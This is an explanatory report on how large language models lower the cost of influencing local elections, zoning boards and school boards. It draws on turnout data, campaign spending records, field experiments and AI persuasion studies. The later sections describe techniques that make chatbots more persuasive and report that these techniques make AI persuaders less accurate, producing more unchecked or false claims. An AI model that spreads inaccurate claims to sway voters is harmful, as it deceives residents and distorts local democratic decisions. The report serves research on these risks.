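# How AI changes the cost of influencing small electorates and local institutions

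## Local elections, boards and hearings, and how influence over them is costed

Local influence campaigns are organised efforts to change how residents vote in local elections or what local officials decide. Candidates, unions, developers, companies and residents' groups run them through mail, advertising, phone calls, home visits, letters to officials and speeches at public meetings. Much of the cost is people's time. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write text and hold conversations, so they can do part of this work for much less money. How much the saving matters depends on how many people make a local decision, how hard they are to reach and what changes their minds.

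### Local governments and the people who sit on them

The United States leaves unusually many decisions to small local bodies. The US Census Bureau's *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026) counts 91,438 local governments in 2025. These include 38,704 counties, cities, towns and townships, 12,535 independent school districts, and 40,199 special districts, which typically run one or two services such as water supply or fire protection.

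The number of elected officials is less certain. The Christian Science Monitor's *America tops half-million elected officials* gives the Census Bureau's 1992 count of 511,039 nationwide, of whom 491,669 held local office, or just under six for each local government. *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for July 26, 2017* put the national total at 519,000, many of them unpaid.

A typical board also has about six members. *Analysis of school district and board member characteristics, 2022*, by Ballotpedia, a non-profit encyclopedia of American elections, lists 82,423 school board members in 13,194 districts. State averages range from 3.45 members per board in West Virginia to 9.97 in Connecticut. Most Florida school boards have five members, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington. City councils range from 5 to 51 members, and the National League of Cities puts the average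 at six. Planning commissions, which advise on land use, commonly have five to nine members. Mayors or councils appoint most planning commissioners, but some towns elect them. In Buxton, Maine, a candidate won the last open seat on the planning board by 325 votes to 258, the Portland Press Herald reported.

On a five-member board, three votes carry a motion. If the other four members split evenly, one person's view decides it.

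### How a zoning case moves from application to vote

Zoning rules set out what owners may build on a piece of land and how they may use it. State laws and local codes differ, but a request to change a property's zoning usually takes this course:

1. The owner or developer files an application and pays a fee.
2. Planning staff check the request against the code and the town's long-range plan, and write a report, usually with a recommendation.
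3. The town gives notice through letters to nearby owners, a sign on the site or a newspaper advertisement.
4. The planning commission holds a hearing. The applicant presents the case, residents speak or send letters, and the commission votes on a recommendation.
5. The city council or county board, often after a hearing of its own, takes the final vote. In some states a formal protest by enough neighbouring owners raises the majority that the applicant needs.
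6. The losing side may go to court.

A public comment is a statement that a resident sends or speaks to a public body before it decides. How much weight officials may properly give it depends on the kind of case. Rezoning is a legislative act, like passing an ordinance, so officials may take public opinion into account. A variance, which excuses one property from a rule, is closer to a court case, so officials have to apply the criteria in the code to the evidence in the record, and many places restrict private conversations with either side. Officials may reject a rezoning because of a hundred letters of opposition, but in a variance case they should consider only the relevant facts in those letters.

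In England, paid planning officers decide most applications under powers the council delegates to them, and a committee of elected councillors decides some of the larger or disputed ones. A campaign there may therefore have to persuade an unelected official.

### Turnout, uncontested seats and margins

An election's date strongly affects turnout. About two-thirds of American municipalities hold off-cycle elections, meaning local elections on a different date from state or national ones, according to Hajnal and Green (2024) in *Big Cities*. They also found that turnout in the latest mayoral elections of the 50 largest cities averaged 37.1% of registered voters and was 7.1% in Dallas.

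Turnout in school board elections is harder to measure, because counties often report the results and district boundaries rarely match county lines. Shepardson, Lyon and colleagues (2026) write in *Capturing Voter Turnout at the School District Level* that there is no credible national average. They matched voters' home addresses to school districts in North Carolina and Washington state from 2013 to 2022, and found average turnout of 46.2% in North Carolina and 41.1% in Washington's November elections. Election timing accounts for much of the variation in turnout.

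| Election | Date | Average turnout, registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor, 12 large cities (Hajnal and Green) | Presidential election day, 2024 | 61.3% |
| Mayor, 28 large cities (Hajnal and Green) | Odd years, 2021 or 2023 | 26.2% |
| School board, North Carolina, 155 races (Shepardson and colleagues) | With presidential elections | 69.3% |
| School board, North Carolina, 230 races | With midterm elections | 47.3% |
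| School board, North Carolina, 132 races | Even years, spring | 24.1% |
| School board, North Carolina, 39 races | Odd years, November | 15.4% |
| School board, North Carolina, 4 races | Odd years, other months | 12.1% |
| School board, Washington | Odd years, November | 41.1% |

The two lowest figures come from few races, and Washington, which votes entirely by mail, shows that off-cycle elections do not always have tiny electorates. Minneapolis had 55% turnout in 2025, which Smart Politics' *This cycle's turnout does not crack the top third* (2025) places outside the top third of the city's municipal elections over the last century, although the city announced it as a record. New York's mayoral race that year drew 2.2 million of about 5.5 million eligible voters, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *2025 had highest local voter turnout in 50 years* (2026). Turnout was more ordinary in Douglas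 County, Kansas, where 80,393 registered voters cast 19,468 ballots, close to the two previous off-year elections, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Voter turnout nearly 25% in Douglas County for 2025* (2025). Less than 3% of registered voters took part in Newark's school board election in the spring of 2024, according to Chalkbeat's *'Pretty impressive'* (2024).

Many seats are uncontested. Ballotpedia's *Analysis of uncontested elections, 2025* (2025) covers 38,477 elections through November of that year, and 68% of them had no more candidates than seats. On 4 November the rate was 61% for school boards, 60% for mayors and 53% for city councils. A few states account for much of the total. Illinois supplied almost a third of the elections, with 83% uncontested, while the rate in Oklahoma was 11%. Ballotpedia's *Analysis of uncontested elections, 2026* adds that the counts are probably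 too low, since some states cancel uncontested elections and leave little record of them.

Studies of school boards alone find lower rates. Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz found that nearly half of races in 16 states went uncontested and that incumbents who ran won more than 80% of the time. Stephens (2025) reports in *Few School Board Races Are Competitive. Here's Why* that their data stop in 2017. In 187 districts that Ballotpedia followed in 2025, 36% of seats were uncontested. Those districts averaged about 26,000 students, so bigger districts seem to attract more candidates. Where nobody opposes the incumbent, a campaign has no votes to win, but it can recruit a challenger or try to influence the incumbent.

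Contested school board races are often fairly close. Ballotpedia's *School board incumbent margin of victory analysis, 2024* found an average gap of 14.7 percentage points between winner and runner-up in contested races with an incumbent, and about 51% of those races ended within 10 points. In the West Oso school district in Texas, Albert Villarreal beat the incumbent, Rose Marie Soto, by four votes. Percentages can mislead because a smaller percentage margin can represent more votes. San Francisco's school board race had a margin of 0.02 points, compared with 0.14 in West Oso, but the gap was 248 votes.

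Local races also sometimes end in ties. In 2026 a council race in Gila Bend, Arizona, ended 67 to 67, and the candidates drew cards for the seat (KIRO 7, *Election tie decided by playing cards*, 2026). A coin flip settled a council race in Pine Island, Minnesota, after each candidate won 711 votes (MPR News, *Tiebreaking coin flip gives Pine Island City Council seat to Delana Weis*, 2026). The mayoral race in Spring Lake Park, also in Minnesota, was tied at 1,401 votes each when Sanders reported on it (*Mayoral race could be decided by which name is drawn from bag*, 2026). Reporters cover ties because they are rare, so these cases don't show how often ties happen, but they show how few votes can decide a local race.

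### Voters and officials as targets

A campaign can try to influence voters or officials, and the two differ in almost every way that affects cost. Voters number in the hundreds or thousands, vote in secret, and may know nothing about the candidates. A typical board has five or seven members, who vote in public and usually have a staff report in front of them. A campaign tries to change voters' opinions or get them to the polls. With officials, it can offer arguments and evidence, but it can also use letters, petitions and speakers to change their estimate of what residents want. Spending per changed vote is a sensible measure for an election but a poor one for a zoning hearing, where the result is a single yes or no and a majority may already exist.

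Among voters, persuasion means changing minds, and mobilisation means getting people who already agree to vote. In the Bangor Daily News, Walztoni (2025) reported a first result of 773 votes to 770 for a school board seat in Bucksport, Maine. Persuading two of the leader's supporters to switch sides would have reversed it, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. By mobilisation alone, the trailing side needed four new voters. A recount then found a tie at 773, with 188 of the 1,734 ballots blank in that race. Either side could have won by persuading one of those 188 people, who had already come to the polls.

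The December runoff drew only 198 votes and ended 124 to 74, but the losing candidate had already announced that she would not take the seat (Walztoni, 2025).

Mobilising supporters matters more as turnout falls. Brookings observes that in off-year elections the groups with a direct stake turn out anyway, and that teachers and their unions dominate school board contests. A campaign with a committed base can win such a race without changing any minds.

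### The two steps of persuasion, and how researchers measure them

To be persuaded, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Receiving it means opening the envelope, answering the door or reading past the first line. The political scientist John Zaller, who built an account of public opinion around these two steps, observed that people who follow politics closely receive most messages but know enough to resist unwelcome ones, while people who pay little attention are easier to persuade but seldom receive any. Local races may make acceptance easier, since many voters have no firm view of a school board candidate, but their indifference also makes them harder to reach.

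Reach is the share of contacted people who see the message or take part in the conversation. The persuasion effect is the change in support that a message causes, in percentage points, relative to people who did not get it. A rise in support from 40% to 44%, for example, is 4 points, though it is also a 10% increase. A 1-point persuasion effect across everyone who votes in a two-candidate race shifts the margin by 2 points, so it could overturn the West Oso result but not an average race, where the gap is 14.7 points.

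Many studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average, rather than in percentage points. For a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), where p is the share who say yes. When opinion is evenly split, the standard deviation is 0.5, or 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations equals 5 points. At 20% support, the same effect equals 4 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, the conversion depends on how spread out the answers are, and a shift of a few points may not change anyone's vote.

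Randomised experiments are the standard way to estimate these effects, because chance alone decides who is assigned the message. In a survey experiment, recruited participants see a message or are paid to hold a conversation, then answer questions. Nearly everyone receives the message, so the result mostly reflects the acceptance step. A field experiment runs under everyday conditions, where people throw leaflets away and ignore calls, so its result reflects both reception and acceptance. However, public records show who voted but not for whom, so researchers studying persuasion have to add a survey or compare precinct totals.

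Small electorates have too few voters for experiments to detect small effects. To detect a 1-point effect reliably (an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, with opinion evenly split), a simple experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group. An experiment that included all 1,734 of Bucksport's voters could reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more. Estimates for small towns therefore have to rely on studies of larger populations.

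### Cost per persuaded voter, and what an LLM changes

Cost per persuaded voter is total spending divided by the number of extra people who support the sponsor's side because of it. Suppose a campaign mails 10,000 voters and spends $1,000 on writing and design and $4,000 on printing and postage. If 40% read the mailing, and it raises support among those readers by 1 percentage point, the campaign gains 40 supporters at $125 each. An LLM that did the writing and design for free would cut the cost per persuaded voter to $100.

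The saving per supporter is larger in a smaller place. Sending the same mailing to 1,000 voters produces 4 extra supporters for $1,400, or $350 each, because the $1,000 writing cost is spread over a tenth as many people. With free writing, the cost is again $100 each. On these invented but plausible numbers, the LLM removes the extra cost per supporter that campaigns in small electorates used to pay when they hired professional writers. A candidate who already writes her own leaflets saves time but no money.

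AI makes other tasks cheaper besides writing. An LLM can tailor a message to parents, retirees and business owners, or translate it for a neighbourhood that the campaign would otherwise skip. It can also read a long zoning file and draft objections that cite it. The biggest change is probably in replying to voters. Each minute of conversation used to take a minute of a volunteer's or paid caller's time, but software can now hold thousands of conversations at once.

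Other costs may not change. Campaigns still have to pay for postage, advertising and phone lists. Voters still have to open the message or agree to start the conversation, and each message may get less attention if every campaign sends more. An LLM can write a letter to a planning commission, but officials can ask whether the person who signed it lives in the town. An LLM also lacks a neighbour's standing with the voter and the record of a parent who has attended school board meetings for years.

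## What a vote cost before AI: local spending records and campaign field experiments

LLMs can only save local campaigns money they already spend, and most spend very little. In *Main findings from a survey of America's school board members*, Valant, Perera and Zerbino (2026) report that 67% of members in small districts spent less than $100 on their latest campaign, while 55% in large districts spent more than $5,000. These figures cover only spending by candidates and their committees, and they leave out losing candidates because the survey was limited to current board members.

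Earlier figures are similar. In a 2018 National School Boards Association survey, 75% of respondents had spent less than $1,000 and 9% more than $5,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Even in large districts, 90% of candidates report spending less than $25,000, the political scientist Jeffrey Henig writes in AASA's *The Politicization of Local School Board Races* (2019). WPR reported that candidates in small Wisconsin districts typically spent a couple of hundred dollars, mostly on yard signs, though candidates in some contested races raised between $2,000 and $8,000. Pennsylvania candidates have often signed a waiver promising to spend no more than $250, according to LehighValleyNews.com's *Big money* (2023).

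The totals for whole districts vary far more. In Minnesota's ISD 197, south of Saint Paul, candidates spent a total of $2,716, which West St. Paul Reader's *2023 ISD 197 School Board Campaign Spending* (2023) calculated from their finance reports. Spending was much higher in the big-city races covered by Chalkbeat's *Spending during Chicago's first school board campaign season exceeded $13 million* (2025) and *More than $1.6 million spent in this year's Denver school board election* (2021), and by Maxwell (2013) for Los Angeles.

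| School board election | Year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ISD 197, Minnesota (candidates only) | 2023 | $2,716 |
| Five largest suburban districts, Minnesota | 2023 | over $336,000 by early November |
| Central Bucks, Pennsylvania | 2023 | over $600,000 raised |
| Denver | 2015 | $796,082 |
| Denver | 2019 | $2.28 million |
| Denver | 2021 | over $1.6 million |
| Los Angeles, three seats (primary) | 2013 | over $4 million |
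| Chicago, ten seats | 2024 | over $13 million |

Central Bucks has 18,000 students, so its campaigns raised about $33 for each of them.

Outside groups supplied much of the money in the expensive races, including more than 80% of it in Los Angeles. Political action committees, which raise money to support or oppose candidates, far outspent the candidates in the five Minnesota districts, according to Star Tribune's *Who's spending big in Minnesota's suburban school board elections?* (2023). Illinois limits what a donor may give a candidate ($6,900 from a person, $13,700 from a company or union), but not what an independent group may spend. Once such spending for or against one candidate passes $100,000, the state lifts the limits for everyone in that district. Two groups, the Illinois Network of Charter Schools and Urban Center, had triggered that rule in most Chicago districts by early October.

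Most outside help is smaller. Education Week (2022) reported that the Campaign for Our Shared Future Action Fund, a liberal group, endorsed 38 candidates and expected to spend about $100,000 in 2022. An even split would be roughly $2,600 each, still many times what a typical small-district candidate spends.

Local campaign spending is best documented for school board races. Pennsylvania candidates file their reports locally, often on paper, and similar filing practices elsewhere make it hard to establish typical spending on council races and local ballot measures.

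### What each contact costs

A campaign's fixed costs, such as a consultant's fee, design work and the voter file, stay the same however many people it contacts. The voter file lists registered voters, their addresses and the elections they voted in. Commercial firms sell versions that also predict whether and how each person will vote. The costs that rise with each contact are printing, postage, canvassers' hours, call and text charges, and advertising views.

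Fixed costs per contact are highest in small electorates, but few small campaigns hire consultants or designers because the fees would exceed their whole budget. AI-written material therefore saves mid-sized campaigns the most, since they can afford professionals but contact too few voters to make the fee per contact small.

Researchers have recorded prices for several kinds of contact, though some of them are old:

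- **Mail.** Rogers and Middleton (2012), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, assumed $0.75 a piece for Oregon in 2008. Consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then, which makes it about $1.15 today.
- **Automated calls.** A recorded call cost about $0.05 in Texas in 2006, according to J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*. Inflation is a poor guide here, because telephone charges have fallen.
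- **Canvassing.** The canvassers in Gerber and Green's *Does canvassing increase voter turnout?* earned $20 an hour in 1998, or about $40 in today's money. A full-time canvasser reaches 40 to 50 people a day, by the estimate in Kalla and Broockman's appendix to *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Each conversation would then cost $6 to $8 in wages, before training and supervision.
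- **Texts and digital adverts.** Both usually cost a few cents or less per message or view. Texting also needs a mobile number for each voter. Sweeney and Visnaw, in *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, got usable numbers from data brokers for 75% of a list of mostly inactive Ohio voters.

A $1,000 campaign can send about 870 leaflets at $1.15 each. In a district with 10,000 registered voters and 15% turnout, mailing everyone costs $11,500, or $7.67 for each person who votes, because 85% of the leaflets go to people who will not. If the campaign instead used past turnout to pick 3,000 people, and 1,200 of them voted, it would pay $3,450, or $2.88 for each voter. When turnout is low, a cheap voter file can therefore save a campaign more than getting the leaflet written for free.

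### What field experiments found in general elections

Most attempts to change votes in American general elections fail. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In the earlier studies, the average effect of contact within two months of a general election was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.55. That is about one extra supporter for every 800 people reached, or one for every 175 at the top of the interval. Low reach does not explain the result, because where they could, they estimated the effect on people the campaign reached.

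Their own experiments tested door-to-door canvassing by Working America, a labour-backed organisation. It recruited voters by mail into online surveys that seemed unconnected with the canvass. Canvassers then knocked on those voters' doors, confirmed who was there, and gave either a persuasive message or an unrelated one. Later surveys compared the two groups. Combining these experiments with the earlier studies of personal contact gave an average effect of 0.58 percentage points (−0.50 to 1.66). At about $7 a conversation, that is $1,200 per persuaded voter. Because the interval includes zero, the true cost may have no upper limit.

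Kalla and Broockman found some exceptions:

- **Early contact.** Campaigns can move opinion months before an election, but the effect fades. Television adverts in the Texas governor's race raised support by 5.4 points per standard unit of advertising, and a week later the effect had disappeared. Mailings for state legislative candidates gained 3 points in August and nothing measurable by October. Sent again in October, they had no clear effect even at first.
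- **Targeting by experiment.** Working America ran early trials to find out which kinds of voter responded, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting, as Kalla and Broockman told campaigners in a short summary. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, because it compares changes over time between people who were canvassed and people who were not. The method also needs thousands of conversations before the real campaign begins, and a town of 2,000 voters cannot supply them.
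- **Unpopular positions.** In Oregon in 2008, a campaign told pro-choice voters where the incumbent senator stood on abortion. Support for his opponent rose by 3.9 points, at about $40 for each vote added to the margin. To find those voters the campaign first had to run a survey that most people do not answer.

### Ballot measures in Oregon

Campaigns do better on ballot questions than in candidate races. Rogers and Middleton studied a 2008 mailing by Defend Oregon, a political action committee that took sides on twelve statewide measures. The committee sent households a guide with recommendations on several measures. The guide had five versions, including separate ones for households that a commercial model rated as progressive, moderate or conservative.

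The researchers chose 700 small and medium-sized precincts and randomly assigned 500 to get the guides and 200 to get nothing. The study covered 320,921 voters and used official precinct results, so it needed no survey. The guides moved ten of the twelve margins in the direction the committee wanted, by between 2.5 and 6 points. A 5-point shift in the margin means 2.5 more people in every hundred on the sponsor's side. The two measures whose margins did not move had little organised opposition and appeared in only one version of the guide.

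Neither turnout nor the share of voters who left the measures blank changed, so the guides must have changed people's choices. Two measures lost statewide by 2.2 points and 1 point, margins smaller than the estimated effect of 5 to 6 points. If the mailing worked as well in larger precincts, both would probably have passed without it.

The cost can be worked out in four steps:

1. Households on the mailing list got an average of 1.2 pieces, which cost $0.90.
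2. The list covered 85% of households with a registered voter, so the average cost across all such households was about $0.77.
3. Dividing by the average effect of 3.5 points gives about $22 for each vote added to the margin.
4. The same mailing worked on twelve measures at once, so Rogers and Middleton divide by twelve and reach $1.84.

A local campaign usually has one measure to win, so $22 is the better guide. A voter who switches sides adds two votes to the margin, so the cost per persuaded voter is twice $22, or $44. But the formula counts each household as one vote, and Oregon had about 1.25 votes per household. Correcting for this lowers the cost to about $35. In today's prices the range is roughly $50 to $70, below the $100 advertising benchmark in later estimates.

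Conditions in Oregon were favourable for influencing votes with guides. Everyone there votes by mail, so people could fill in the ballot at home with the guide beside it. The guides were also written to look neutral, and voters faced a dozen questions that they had probably thought very little about.

### Mayoral and county races

The most detailed experiment in a city election took place in Arezzo, an Italian city with 77,386 eligible voters. Kendall, Nannicini and Trebbi (2014), in *How Do Voters Respond to Information?*, worked with the incumbent mayor's 2011 campaign and randomly assigned the city's 95 precincts to get a message about his competence, a message about his left-wing values, both or neither. In each group that got a message, half the precincts received it only by post. In the other half, volunteers also phoned about a quarter of households, talked for two minutes and played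 a 30-second recording of the mayor.

The mayor's share of the official vote was 4.1 points higher in precincts where volunteers called with the competence message than in precincts that got no message. In a survey limited to voters in households the campaign had called, the effect was 9.5 points. Messages sent only by post had no clear effect, and no message changed turnout. The mayor won with 51.3%, just enough to avoid a runoff.

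The 9.5% and 4.1-point estimates don't fit together well. If calls move 9.5% of the people in a called household, and the campaign calls a quarter of households, the citywide effect should be about 2.4 points. Kendall and colleagues get a similar 2.7 points when they pool all the precincts with calls, so 4.1 is probably too high. At the survey's 9.5%, gaining one extra supporter took about ten or eleven completed calls, or 26 minutes of talking. That time would cost about $9 at $20 an hour, not counting unanswered calls, but the campaign used unpaid volunteers.

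In a Connecticut mayoral race, the challenger's margin rose by one vote for every 12 households that got his mailings, according to J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?*. If each household received three pieces at $0.75 each, a vote added to the margin cost $27. The table compares this race with other local experiments. It gives effects on support in percentage points, as Kalla and Broockman recorded or recalculated them.

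| Race | Contact | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor, Connecticut | Mail | 4 | −1 to 9 |
| Mayor, Philadelphia, Democratic primary | Paid canvassers | 11 | 3 to 20 |
| County commission, primary | Candidate at the door | 42 | 5 to 80 |
| County commission, primary | Volunteers at the door | 18 | −7 to 44 |
| County commission, primary | Volunteer calls | 19 | 3 to 34 |
| County commission, general election | Candidate at the door | 21 | 0 to 41 |
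| County commission, general election | Leaflet left at the door | 5 | −10 to 20 |
| County commission, another primary | Road signs | −1 | −8 to 5 |
| Mayor, primary | Yard signs | −1 | −13 to 10 |
| Magistrate, general election | Canvassers at the door | 24 | −64 to 112 |

The largest effects are also the least precisely estimated. The true effects are probably well below 20 or 40 points, because small experiments are noisy and researchers are more likely to write up a surprising success than a failure. The Philadelphia result is more reliable, and at $7 a conversation it implies a cost of about $64 per persuaded voter. Canvassing there took place six weeks before the election, and the first survey followed a week later. By the last week of the campaign, the estimated effect was 9 points and no longer distinguishable from zero.

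The candidate's own visits seem to work best. In *What Persuades Voters?*, Barton, Castillo and Petrie (2014) varied both who made the contact and what the material said in the county commission general election. They concluded that personal visits persuade voters because spending an evening going door to door shows that a candidate is serious. If they are right, a message that takes no effort to send may be less persuasive, however well AI writes it.

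### Why voters without a party label may be easier to move

Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference between kinds of election to what voters already know. By the last weeks of a general election, people have heard most of the arguments and can tell from the party name on the ballot which candidate they are likely to agree with, so one more leaflet adds little. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, and a ballot measure has no party name beside it, so voters have less information to guide them and a new argument may influence them more.

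Most school board ballots don't show candidates' parties. In the survey by Valant and colleagues, only 12% of board members served in districts that print party labels on the ballot. Another 19% said that parties were involved in other ways, such as endorsing candidates. In those districts, voters can learn about a candidate's party ties from a leaflet or a neighbour even though the ballot omits them.

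The evidence fits the explanation only loosely. Across 23 estimates for ballot measures, the average effect was 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0), but twelve of those estimates come from one Oregon mailing. For primaries the average was 4.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4, so the true effect could be zero. The most direct comparison comes from North Carolina in 2016, where canvassers left leaflets about the governor's race, which had party labels, and a state Supreme Court race, which did not. Support rose by about 9 points in the court race and 3.5 in the governor's race, but the difference could be due to chance.

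Party labels don't fully explain the results either. Arezzo's main candidates stood for rival party coalitions, and the county commission race in which the candidate's visits worked was a general election with party nominees. In both races, voters may have known little about the candidates. Kendall and colleagues reach a similar view, since their simulations favour sending everyone the message about competence. The road and yard signs failed in low-profile primaries without party cues, so the absence of a label does not make every kind of contact work.

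None of the candidate races in Kalla and Broockman's review was for a school board. In a low-profile, nonpartisan race, a reasonable guess is that a good mailing has an effect of 1 to 4 points among people who read it, and that a conversation has perhaps a larger one. The experiments measure the effect of one side adding a contact while everything else stays the same, but opponents can send mailings too.

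### Persuasion and mobilisation when few people vote

In a general election with party labels, campaigns get more from mobilising supporters than from trying to convert opponents, but mobilising is still expensive. Two pieces of ordinary get-out-the-vote mail cost $400 to $500 for each extra voter, according to a review that Rogers and Middleton cite. In North Carolina, Working America's canvass raised turnout by almost 2 points, which at $7 a conversation is at least $350 for each extra voter. The method of contact also matters. In an early trial in New Haven, personal contact raised turnout but paid phone banks did not, according to *Getting Out the Vote* by Bowers, Coppock and Colhoun, though other researchers disputed the analysis of the trial.

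Letters from volunteers may raise turnout more where it is low. Vote Forward, an American group whose volunteers write to voters by hand, tested two campaigns in a 2023 state Supreme Court election and reported the results in *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023*. Among voters of colour, 33% of whom would have voted anyway, the letters raised turnout by 0.6 points. Among mostly white, Democratic-leaning voters, whose turnout was already 69%, the rise was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Both letters named the candidates and linked to a nonpartisan guide, without saying whom to support.

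An effect of 0.6 points means one extra vote for about every 167 letters. A stamp then cost 63 cents, so each extra vote took $105 in postage, and the volunteers were unpaid. Some of the extra voters will support the other side. If three in four back the sponsor, four extra voters add only two votes to the margin, so each vote added to the margin costs $210, compared with $22 for the Oregon guides.

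That comparison favours persuasion in contests where voters have no firm view, but it draws on two very different elections. Oregon's voters were already taking part in a presidential election, so the guides only had to influence a choice they were about to make. In a school board race with 12% turnout, most people who get a persuasive leaflet will not vote. Such a race has far more nonvoters to mobilise, but Vote Forward did not test voters with turnout that low, and many of these nonvoters may not know an election is taking place.

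Contacting voters cheaply does not guarantee votes. In the 2006 Texas Republican primary, Governor Rick Perry recorded a call supporting Don Willett, a state Supreme Court justice he had appointed. Willett's campaign sent it to more than 200,000 households the day before the vote. According to J-PAL, researchers randomly chose which precincts got the calls, and in the smallest and largest precincts they randomised by household. The calls reached 85% of their targets, though for 54% that meant an answering machine. They had no significant effect on turnout or on the vote, even though the contest seemed ideal for persuasion, with no party cue, an obscure office, and a governor who was very popular with the people called.

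Kalla and Broockman estimate that the calls raised Willett's support by 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.6. The point estimate implies a cost of about $12 per persuaded voter, far less than the estimates for mail in Oregon or paid canvassers in Philadelphia. But the interval includes zero and negative values, so the calls may have had no effect or slightly helped his opponent. At five cents a call, a campaign can afford to contact everyone, but it gains nothing if the calls don't change what people do.

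## Survey experiments on how far AI conversations move opinion

Unlike a recorded call, an LLM can answer a voter's objections. In a series of large survey experiments since 2024, paid participants have rated their opinion on a political question before and after chatting with an LLM that argued for one side.

### A ballot question in Massachusetts

The closest test to a local question is in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025). Shortly before the November 2024 election, 501 participants chatted with an AI about Question 4, a statewide measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. They first rated their support from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes) and explained their view in their own words. Their starting position determined which AI they talked to.

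| Starting position | Comparison | People | Difference in final position | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | AI arguing for yes, against a control chat | 99 | 14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| 20 to 80 | AI arguing for yes, against AI arguing for no | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Above 80 | AI arguing for no, against a control chat | 209 | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 |

Strong opponents moved about 15 points, but they had started below 20, so on average they still leaned towards no. The 22.7 points in the middle row is the gap between people who heard opposite cases. That group had no control chat, so the effects of the two sides can't be separated, though an even split would be about 11 points each. All the groups are small, and the true effect on strong opponents could be as low as 6 points.

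In their tests in national elections, Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote, which helps to convert points on the scale into votes. In the 2024 US presidential race, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of political adverts tested in earlier elections, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). In the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, people who had talked with AIs arguing for opposing sides ended up about 10 points apart on the scale and 6 to 10 points apart in their stated vote. Most of a large shift on the scale therefore seems to become stated votes. If that held in Massachusetts, each side's AI would have gained roughly ten stated votes for every hundred conversations with people in the middle.

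### Facts, and what happens to accuracy

Lin and colleagues also removed parts of the conversation to see which mattered. When they told the AI to argue without facts or evidence, the gap between people who had talked with rival AIs fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instead added techniques one at a time. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. The table gives the gain from each technique and a judgement of whether a small campaign could use it.

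| Technique | Gain, points | Effect without it | Open to a small campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 | 6.1 to 6.9 | Yes, if voters agree to talk |
| Telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 | Yes, it takes one instruction |
| Training for persuasion, freely available models | 2.3 | 7.3 | Hardly, it needs thousands of recorded conversations |
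| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 | Hardly, for the same reason |
| Ten times more computing power in training the model | 1.6 | 10.6 | Yes, by waiting for newer models |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 | 8.5 | Yes, with voter data |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A national party or a consultancy could pay for this training once and sell the resulting chatbot to local candidates.

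Two techniques that canvassers have developed moved opinion less than simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible. One was moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

Factual claims don't have to be true to persuade. In the preprint of the same study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) estimated that each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to rely on information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the methods that made AI more persuasive also systematically made it less accurate.

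The AI's claims were more accurate in the Massachusetts test, with a median score of 90 out of 100 and no significant difference between the two sides. But much has been published about psychedelics, while the public record on a first-time school board candidate may be a paragraph in the local paper. An AI that needs 25 claims about her will soon run out of true ones unless the campaign supplies documents, so false claims are probably a bigger risk in local races than these experiments suggest.

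### What tailoring to the individual adds

Most scholars believe that tailoring a message to the person makes it more persuasive, according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, although others dispute it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the gain in AI conversations is small. They gave the AI a person's starting opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations labelled with age, party and other personal details, and used the same details to choose among its replies. Across the three methods, the gain was 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the effect of an untailored conversation, and no single method added more than 1 point.

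Lin and colleagues found the same in Poland, where an AI that made broadly appealing arguments did about as well as one that adapted them to the voter. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran American experiments on controversial issues and found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. The result for interactive messages conflicts with the British finding that conversation beats a written message by about 3 points, so it is less certain that conversation helps than that tailoring adds little.

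Personal data may add little partly because the AI already adapts to each person by replying to whatever objections they raise. A school board campaign therefore has little reason to buy detailed personal data for its chatbot, beyond the voter file it needs to identify whom to contact.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

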